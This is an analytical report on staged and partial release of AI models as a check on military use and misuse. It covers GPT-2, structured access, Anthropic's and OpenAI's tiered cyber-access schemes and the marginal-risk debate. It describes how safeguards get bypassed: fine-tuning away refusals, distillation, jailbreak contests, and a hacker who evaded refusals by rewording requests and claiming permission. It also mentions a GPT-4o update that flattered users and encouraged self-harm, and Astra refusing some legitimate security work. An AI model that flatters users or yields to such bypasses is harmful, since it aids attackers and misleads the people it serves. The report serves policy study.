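# Staged and Partial Release of AI Capabilities as a Limit on Military Use and Misuse

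## What developers can release and what they can hold back

Partial release means supplying some components of an AI system, some know-how about it or some access to it while withholding the complete system. A company makes a partial release when it sells answers from a model but keeps the model on its own servers, or when it posts a finished model for anyone to download but keeps the training data. Staged release is partial release in steps, each of which opens the system to more people or adds capability. Developers have both commercial and safety reasons for holding things back, and outsiders often cannot tell which weighed more.

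The safety reason for holding back a capability is spillover, its spread to users or uses the developer did not intend. Spillover can take the form of misuse by private actors or use by armed forces. Modified versions of freely downloadable image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Meta's licence explicitly prohibits military use of its published models, but they were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite this case in *Beyond the Binary* to show how little a licence can enforce.

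Military use and misuse differ mainly in the user's resources. A fraudster usually wants something cheap that works at once, so losing an account may be enough to stop them. An army has a budget, engineers and the backing of its country's law, so it can adapt what it finds. Hackers working for a state fall somewhere between. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several such groups, which had used OpenAI's models for offensive cyber operations.

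### The parts of an AI system

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, starts as a very large mathematical function with arbitrary settings. Developers train it by repeatedly running text through it, comparing its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusting the settings to reduce the error. The resulting settings are called the model's weights, or parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

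Developers can release or hold back much more than the weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, places datasets, code and weights at the core, with computing infrastructure beneath them and the product people use on top. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) divides models more finely, into 17 components, and defines three classes of openness. The lowest class requires little more than the final weights and some documentation, while the highest also requires the training data and snapshots of the weights taken during training. A coarser list of seven items is enough for studying spillover, where the question is what a recipient could do with each item alone.

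Of the things a developer can release, weights give the recipient the most. Whoever holds them can run the model unobserved, alter it and pass on copies. Özcan and colleagues point out that the holder cannot rebuild the model from scratch without the training code and data. This hardly matters to most unintended users, because the costly work has already been done. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service. "Open source" is a stricter term, borrowed from software, and many models labelled open source come without their training data or full code.

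Weights can't be used without computing hardware, chiefly graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines in early 2025 took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips with the model compressed, and at least twelve at full precision with the longest inputs. The chips cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000, not including servers. Renting them is often easier. Someone who has only the hardware can run published models but needs data and skill from elsewhere to train a new one.

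Training code is the software that adjusts a model's weights. It produces nothing without data and hardware, but a recipient who has both can use it to repeat the training and change it. Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that the recipient could, for instance, delete the part that penalises unsafe behaviour. Released code can also be incomplete, and it will usually not run if it depends on software libraries that exist only inside the developer's company.

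Releasing training data lets outsiders see what a model learned from and reuse the data. The Pile, a text collection of about 1,350 gigabytes published by the open research collective EleutherAI, was used in many later datasets and models, including the first of Meta's LLaMA series. Training a model on released data still requires hardware and code.

Methods and know-how are the published papers, the settings of a training run and engineers' unwritten skills. Someone who receives only a method must still pay to make a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, nevertheless classes technical papers, training code and settings as "components for replication" and rates their potential for misuse as high, since other people can repurpose them.

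When a developer offers a model as a service, users receive its answers but not the model itself. They send requests through a chat window, or from other software through an application programming interface (API). The developer can log, cap or refuse requests, or close an account. It can also withdraw a version of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testing showed that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which, by the count of Casper and colleagues, is downloaded more than three million times a month.

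Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit what users can get from a model. A developer can publish a filter by itself for other people to use in protecting their own products. It can also release a filter with a model's weights, but anyone who holds the weights can switch the filter off. Basdevant and colleagues class safety measures as attributes of a whole system, not of the model, which explains much of the trouble with open weights. Filters and logs are part of the surrounding product, so they are missing when the model is released alone.

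Fine-tuning and distillation make these parts less separate than the list suggests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. It costs a fraction of the original training. A law firm can use it to make a model better at drafting contracts, and others can use it to remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken safeguards by accident. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Because it doesn't require the other model's weights, people can use it to copy some of the abilities of a model offered only through a closed service. Developers also use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. The Chinese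 company DeepSeek did so with its reasoning model R1, and the smaller of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, ran on a personal computer.

### Five ways of being partial

A developer that wants to give something and keep something can divide along several lines, which have quite different weaknesses.

A developer can publish a small model and keep the large one. This is easy to do, but a smaller model, as Shevlane notes, is generally worse at everything, so the public loses useful capabilities along with dangerous ones.

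A developer can also stage a release by date, publishing the full model later. This follows the custom in computer security of keeping a newly found flaw quiet for a while so that defenders can repair it. The delay works only if the withheld material doesn't leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

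Developers can give some people access that others do not get. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) discusses *differential access* in cybersecurity, where defenders receive a capability that others lack, more of it, or priority in the queue for computing power. In the most restrictive form, "Deny by Default", only selected defenders receive anything. A developer can withdraw an account on a service, but Solaiman considers it unreliable to restrict who receives a file, because researchers share things with one another and nobody can monitor all of that sharing, though the restriction still makes copying somewhat harder.

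A developer can divide a model's capabilities by function, blocking some tasks and permitting the rest. Google's image-analysis service could recognise only the faces of a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use that feature. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, allowed users to extract keywords from a passage, forbade spam and left social-media posts to case-by-case review. Developers can also use data filtering, which removes material on a dangerous subject before training so that the model does not learn it. All of these methods are hard to apply when the harmful skill and the useful one are nearly the same, as with attacking and defending computer networks.

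The remaining option is to release some components and withhold others. Most open-weight releases leave out the data and often the code. In 2019, Microsoft researchers took a more unusual approach with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users without that code could not use the model, while users who found a substitute online, which was possible, could use it fully and get the offensive replies too. For Shevlane, this illustrates a general difficulty with "how to" information, because no amount of it would have allowed only the good uses.

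### GPT-2 in 2019

The term "staged release" comes from a case that used four of these divisions at once. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for several paragraphs in a matching style, but only about half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the dataset, the training code and the weights, and would publish a much smaller version with a technical paper and the code for generating text. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing.

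OpenAI wrote that some researchers could reproduce the work, but that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". In May it named the approach "staged release" and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with pauses in which people could study each one. It also began sharing the larger versions with selected partners under agreement.

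| 2019 | Parameters released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a baseline for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | Report on the process, a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A trained detector of GPT-2 text |

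(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The pauses did produce research. In August OpenAI reported a study from its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. By November the Cornell partners had scored the credibility of the different model sizes on a ten-point scale, giving 6.07 to the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 to the next size up and 6.91 to the full model. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is somewhat unsatisfactory, because a developer that compares each stage only with the previous one will nearly always find a small difference.

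Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had earlier estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or better. OpenAI still published the full model, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Staging the release may have prevented misuse, the model may have been too weak to be useful to criminals, or, as OpenAI acknowledged, misuse may have gone undetected. By August, while it was still withholding the full model, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

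Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering public-relations tactic. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) laid out the argument that newspapers cover research more eagerly when it sounds dangerous, and that OpenAI had given journalists access to a model it was keeping from other scientists. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, recorded that researchers complained of hype and damage to scientific openness, while people in AI policy mostly approved. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Jack Clark, the company's policy director, answered that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research and that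 somebody had to create them. The public record does not settle OpenAI's motive. But the company had said from the start that it wanted to provoke a discussion, which is hard to do without attracting attention, so evidence that it sought attention does not count for much against the rest of its account.

### From staged weights to staged access

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. It said that selling access would pay for its research, and that broadening access over time felt safer than publishing a model and being unable to adjust access later.

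Shevlane, at the University of Oxford, named this kind of arrangement structured access, which he defines as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that the developer builds by technical and often bureaucratic means. It has to keep the user from doing harm with the system and from escaping that restriction by modifying or reproducing the system. This requires two sets of controls. *Use controls* determine who may do what. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and refuse customers who want it for diagnosis. *Modification and reproduction controls* protect the use controls, and range from ordinary secrecy and security against theft to query quotas, which make the model harder to distil.

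Structured access relies on the fact that software is both information that can be copied and a tool that can be used. A developer can let people use certain abilities of a model through a service without giving them the file that contains it. Shevlane therefore classes the staged release of GPT-2 as "selective disclosure" rather than structured access, because once people had downloaded a version, OpenAI could neither monitor what they did with it nor take it back. He allows that a developer might build controls into software that runs on the user's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key, but he thinks this would be difficult.

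The best-known overview of release choices is a gradient that Irene Solaiman of the model-hosting company Hugging Face developed in 2023 from the previous five years of releases.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More over a period of time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
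| Cloud or API | Programmable use, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component | BLOOM |

More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder for its developer to control. Solaiman also found that large companies had moved toward closed releases since GPT-2, while the most open releases came mostly from organisations founded for openness. Staged release, the second level, fits the scale a little awkwardly because a system released in stages moves along the scale, as GPT-2 did before it ended up available to download.

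Two years later Solaiman and her co-authors argued that the gradient left out whether people can use a component once it is released. They split access into *resourcing* (hardware and money), *technical usability* (software and interfaces that spare the user expertise) and *utility* (what the system is good for, including the languages it handles). DeepSeek's V3 shows how much availability and ease of use can differ. In early 2025 the chips to run this open-weight model cost at least $256,000, yet DeepSeek's own service sold its output at $1.10 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A closed model with a free chat window may well reach more people than an open one with no service around it, including what Solaiman and her colleagues call malicious actors with low computer literacy. This matters for spillover because the price of hardware screens out small-time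 misusers but does very little to stop an army.

The meaning of "staged release" has changed since 2019, when OpenAI released a larger model at each stage, giving everyone permanent access to a weaker model first. Casper and colleagues now use "staged deployment" to mean gradually widening access before the weights become public, through beta tests, gated access, or more experimental methods such as split deployment, in which part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's. The term has no agreed definition for models that never leave the developer's servers, but it usually means giving access to a few users first, perhaps without fine-tuning, and to more if no serious problem appears. With staged access, those first users can use the full model, and the developer can still cut them off.

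Some recent proposals would never open the most capable systems to the public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes broad access to weaker systems, but would offer the most capable ones only through hosted interfaces or structured-access agreements, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. Above a certain capability, nobody should build or deploy a system at all. Defence is among the uses listed for the most capable tier, so an armed force can be an approved customer. Under such a scheme, military spillover means uptake by a force that the developer did not approve.

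## The case for partial release

Opinion on partial release falls roughly into three camps. Some people believe that developers can keep dangerous capabilities from hostile users and still give the public most of the benefit. Others believe that withholding capabilities fails or does harm, and a third group wants governments rather than companies to control access. The first group includes Anthropic and OpenAI, which make some of the frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Both companies sell the access they restrict, so their claims should be read with some caution, but Shevlane had set out the academic version of the argument by 2022.

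Shevlane thought that AI researchers took too narrow a view by debating only which papers, code and weights to publish. The alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without having a copy. Shevlane expected this to work best through cloud services, but thought that the services and the institutions around them needed much more development.

The most obvious advantage of partial release is that the developer can change the terms of access later. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that a person spreads over many requests. By October it had let some approved organisations use them with no retention, as an interim measure. A developer can also correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the changelog in the model's *System Card* (2026) records that by 11 June the company had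 changed how one of its restrictions worked. That month, after a US export directive, Anthropic cut off all access to Fable 5, and it later restored it. No developer could cut off access to weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Partial release can also give defenders more time, which is more useful in cybersecurity than it was with GPT-2. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 mostly allowed time for study, because nobody could make newspaper readers permanently immune to machine-written propaganda. But a programmer can permanently fix a flaw in a web browser for everyone who installs the update, so an attacker who gets an equally capable model a year later won't find that flaw there. Giving defenders the model first can therefore have a lasting effect, even if their lead is temporary.

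The public loses less under partial release than it would if the developer released only a smaller model. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions triggered none of the new restrictions, and that in those sessions the public version performed effectively as well as the restricted-access version. That figure is an average over all users, and a biologist would have triggered the restrictions far more often because they covered most requests about biology.

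### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried the idea of a head start in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not plan to offer to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

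Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to break into software. According to MeriTalk, the company said the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements that make a model better at repairing software also make it better at breaking in. If so, a developer cannot easily build a model that only repairs software, and has to choose which customers get access instead.

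Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners could scan their own code and open-source code, and could run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a public report within 90 days, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had known the details.

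Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering anything like Mythos Preview to everyone. In the meantime, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A small group with access could therefore protect many people without it, since a phone's owner benefits when the manufacturer fixes the phone's code.

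In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it made a general release with safeguards it called robust enough. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that week, but the two statements are in tension, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was still trying to break the safeguards on launch day.

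### One model in two configurations

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing members could use it. The extra safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect certain kinds of request on four subjects and stop the main model from answering.

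| Subject | What the classifiers stop |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting flaws, and other steps of an attack such as reconnaissance and moving through a network, even where the work could be defensive |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests, not only those about weapons |
| Distillation | Requests that look like part of an effort to train another model on Fable 5's answers |
| Frontier AI development | Work on the largest training runs, such as pipelines for training data and the design of AI chips |

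The Anthropic system card describes the mechanism for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything it flags to a second language model. Anthropic trained that model on examples of misuse and on attacks from its own automated testers. The two results together determine whether the conversation can continue. If it cannot, users of Anthropic's apps see a notice and get an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Software that uses Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal with a stated reason, unless its developer has opted to have the weaker model answer instead.

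One of Anthropic's tests indicates how much this withholds. The testers gave each model known crashes in a version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The testers had removed some of Firefox's defences, so neither figure measures how often an attack would succeed against real users. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5, the public version, added nothing to what people could already do, because it hands such work to Opus 4.8.

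Anthropic was less certain of the judgement behind its broad restriction on biology. It thought that Mythos 5 could not replace the few world-class experts a team would need to develop a new biological weapon, but it was less sure of this than with earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists each worked with a specialist in language models to design a defence for crops against an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with an expert in plant disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours. Six pairs are too few to prove much, but the result makes it easier to see why Anthropic blocked ordinary biology work along with dangerous work and promised to narrow the block later.

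A developer can exempt a customer from one restriction and keep the others in place. For example, Anthropic planned to lift its limits on biology and chemistry for approved biologists but keep those on hacking. This is trusted access, a form of structured access in which vetted users get capabilities withheld from the public.

In August Anthropic also began dividing access by output. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside a scanning product. Customers submit code they own and get back a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit.

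By October Anthropic had merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access, open to applications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models block most cybersecurity work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported a test in which Anthropic set Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. With the public safeguards, the classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level of approval they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. At the next level they stopped none, and the model completed 34. The protection at that level therefore depends almost entirely on whom Anthropic admits, though Anthropic still blocks the most destructive actions, such as deploying ransomware, in real time.

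### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI adopted a similar system. A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to the top tiers of its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. The scheme already covered thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to an AFP report in The Standard. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse less often so that defenders could test their own systems.

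In August, The Stack reported, OpenAI added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue members use the company's general-purpose models with looser safeguards for defensive work. Red members may also simulate attacks, and get models OpenAI trained specially for security. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises most firms to begin with Blue and requires separate approval for Red.

| Company and level | Who can get it | What it adds |
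|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, smaller security firms, some individual researchers | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Company and government teams that test defences by attacking them, and specialist testing firms | Authorised simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A few organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, after a review with the US government | The fewest blocks |
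| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved security teams and practitioners | Reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval | Simulated attacks, specially trained models |

OpenAI became more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its next general-purpose model. It told reporters on 1 September that Astra was the first model it planned to release that met its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that under the right conditions Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that only a small group of testers, including the US government, would at first get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI said it would extend them through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in how the model behaved. In one evaluation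 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra might also refuse requests from people doing legitimate security work.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. Researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that a select group of Red customers got it first, with the rest to follow within weeks. Google has taken a similar approach, offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual limits on hacking.

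OpenAI's design is the safer of the two when someone gets past the safeguards, though it requires the company to train and guard an additional model. Someone who defeats Fable 5's classifiers can use all of Mythos 5's capabilities, because the two have identical weights, whereas someone who talks Astra out of a refusal gets Astra's own considerable hacking skill but not the extra skill that OpenAI trained into GPT-6 Cyber.

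### Who chooses the defenders

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it also criticised the idea behind Glasswing. It wrote that it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted automated and more objective checks of identity and purpose that could admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. Anthropic's argument for strict limits, as paraphrased by The Standard, is that they give defenders a head start before attackers can exploit the flaws.

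Each position has some merit. Town water companies and volunteers who maintain small software libraries also face attackers, and nobody had invited them to join Glasswing in April. But each additional account is one more that someone can steal or obtain by lying, and anyone who learns what an automated check looks for can pass it. Anthropic could also reply that a few dozen well-chosen members protect many people who never apply.

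Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that security firms, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A company that chooses which defenders get access therefore gives some of its own customers an advantage over others. OpenAI's objective checks would reduce that power, though OpenAI would still write the criteria.

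By the autumn the disagreement had narrowed. Anthropic had opened its programme to applications, including from individual researchers at the lowest level, and OpenAI was restricting its strongest cyber capabilities to a handful of partners. One likely reason is that OpenAI's models had weaker cyber capabilities in the spring. On a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview reached 69% of the available milestones and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 34%. The comparison is imperfect, since GPT-5.4-Cyber was a specialised model and Anthropic published the numbers. Still, OpenAI's preference for wide access weakened once it had a model it considered critically dangerous, which suggests that the preference depended partly on how dangerous its models were.

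Governments now also have a say in who gets access. Anthropic reviews applicants for its highest level of access together with the US government, so central review at that level now involves both a company and a state.

### What the case must assume

The case for partial release depends on safeguards that can withstand attack. Anthropic expected its classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be unbreakable, and its tests broadly fit that. In a public contest on a similar set of safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, or ways round the safeguards, that each worked on a single task, and none that worked on most tasks. But the contestants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with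 57% on Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get answers to single hacking questions. After about two more days it sometimes got several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get a whole one.

A few days of expert work to get past the restrictions will deter most criminals, but an intelligence service can easily do that work. It may also be able to avoid the restrictions entirely. Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unrestricted biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were prioritizing the attempt. The assumption that restrictions prevent misuse looks fairly sound for private individuals but much weaker for hostile militaries, where it partly depends on their not trying.

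They must also assume that the model's answers do not teach the skill. Anthropic evidently doubts this, since one of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to detect distillation, and the company said it had already identified large-scale attempts to copy its models' abilities. Giving people repairs instead of conversations with the model leaves them much less to learn from. But anyone who compares the old code with the repaired code can see where the flaw was and attack people who have not yet updated.

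The head start also requires a long enough reproduction lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others reaching it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI had Astra by September, but it too restricted access to its most dangerous functions. The relevant lag is therefore the time until somebody releases such a model without safeguards, and the most careful developers have little control over that.

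Finally, defenders have to use the months that partial release gives them. Help Net Security reported that Glasswing members had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, but Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not reduced cyber risk enough. Anthropic had already said in June that finding flaws was no longer the slow part. Confirming them, reporting them to the people responsible and getting the fixes installed took longer, and most of that work falls to people outside Anthropic.

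## The case that withholding fails or does harm

Opponents of withholding AI capabilities make two separate claims. Some think it is futile because attackers soon find comparable capabilities in models that anyone can download. Others think it does harm because it gives a few companies and governments control over a useful technology and keeps honest people from using it. An official might consider restrictions pointless but harmless, or might believe they stop criminals but burden everyone else too much.

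### Good enough for ordinary crime

Tom Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) bluntly states the futility claim. Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, was responding to a call to act from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) said that AI would improve defence over time but was also making threats faster, larger in scale and more sophisticated. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine AI's hacking skills to well-meaning users. That is an inference, since a government can urge organisations to improve their security and still want to restrict the models.

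Uren's own argument requires only that open-weight models be good enough for ordinary crime, even if the best closed models are better. He cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, with models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released one to two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren concedes that such a model can't run a whole attack on command, but thinks it already speeds up an expert's work.

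His main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research obtained the hacker's working files, including a CV he had edited on the machine he used for the attacks. He was evidently not highly skilled. He gave vague instructions, and the models looked for weaknesses, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and repeated that he had permission to test the system.

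The hacker used two closed models, so the case is better evidence that the safeguards of late 2025 were weak than that open weights are dangerous. Uren says the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer, but this is his judgement, not a test result. Developers have also tightened their safeguards since then, as Anthropic's autumn test of Opus 5.5 indicated.

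Other evidence supports Uren more directly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it matched leading US models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. Graphistry's researchers suspected that Z.ai had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers were right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models helped train a rival that anyone can download, even though both companies had kept their weights secret.

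One company's caution also doesn't bind the others. Özcan and colleagues point out that a company can freely publish, after very little evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Uren, who calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", therefore wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. He wants them to put less effort into mandatory safeguards and export bans and more into securing public and private computer systems.

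### Judging a release by what it adds

The academic version of this argument concerns *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it: identifying the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models add to the risk, judging how easily people could defend against the added risk, and stating the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of these steps.

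They also worked through two examples themselves, with very different results.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Lone hackers, small groups, states | Individuals and online groups |
| Existing risk | Attackers had long used automated tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
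| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms taking images down |
| Added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts could target specific people, and did |
| New defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them | Abusers will keep using models already released |
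| Result in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The first result is out of date because AI has become far better at finding and exploiting flaws. Its main assumption is also awkward for opponents of restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues considered the risk low partly because they expected defenders to keep better access to the best tools, the same advantage that Anthropic and OpenAI say they want to preserve.

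Marginal risk also depends on who the attacker is. State hackers already have automated tools and skilled staff, so an open model helps them less than it helps an amateur. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think the added risk from the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because few others can afford to run and modify them. They add that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, so others can easily get it even if the hardware remains expensive.

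The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries, described broad agreement by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. It also warned of a "boiling frog" problem. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after twenty releases the risk is more than two and a half times what it was. Judging releases by marginal risk is safe only if someone has first set a limit on the total risk society will accept.

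Choosing the baseline is also difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several that developers use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own last model and competitors' models. If companies use competitors' models as the baseline, two of them can each justify a release by pointing to the other's. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially critical of developers who compare each open-weight release with the previous one, calling the practice "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". OpenAI reasoned much as these developers did when it released the full GPT-2.

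Marginal risk is a sensible test for one developer deciding about one model, because that developer cannot undo what others have already published. It works less well for a government, whose rules for all developers will affect the baseline itself. Tse and colleagues keep the test but add a limit on total risk, which depends on how much harm a society can absorb. They also think an open-weight model becomes too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Their position is striking because Z.ai co-wrote the framework, which recommends staged release or vetted access for models of intermediate risk.

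### Who decides what a model may do

Restrictions may do more harm than good even if they stop some misuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that their six steps aren't enough to decide whether to release a model, partly because the steps leave out the benefits the public loses when a developer keeps it closed.

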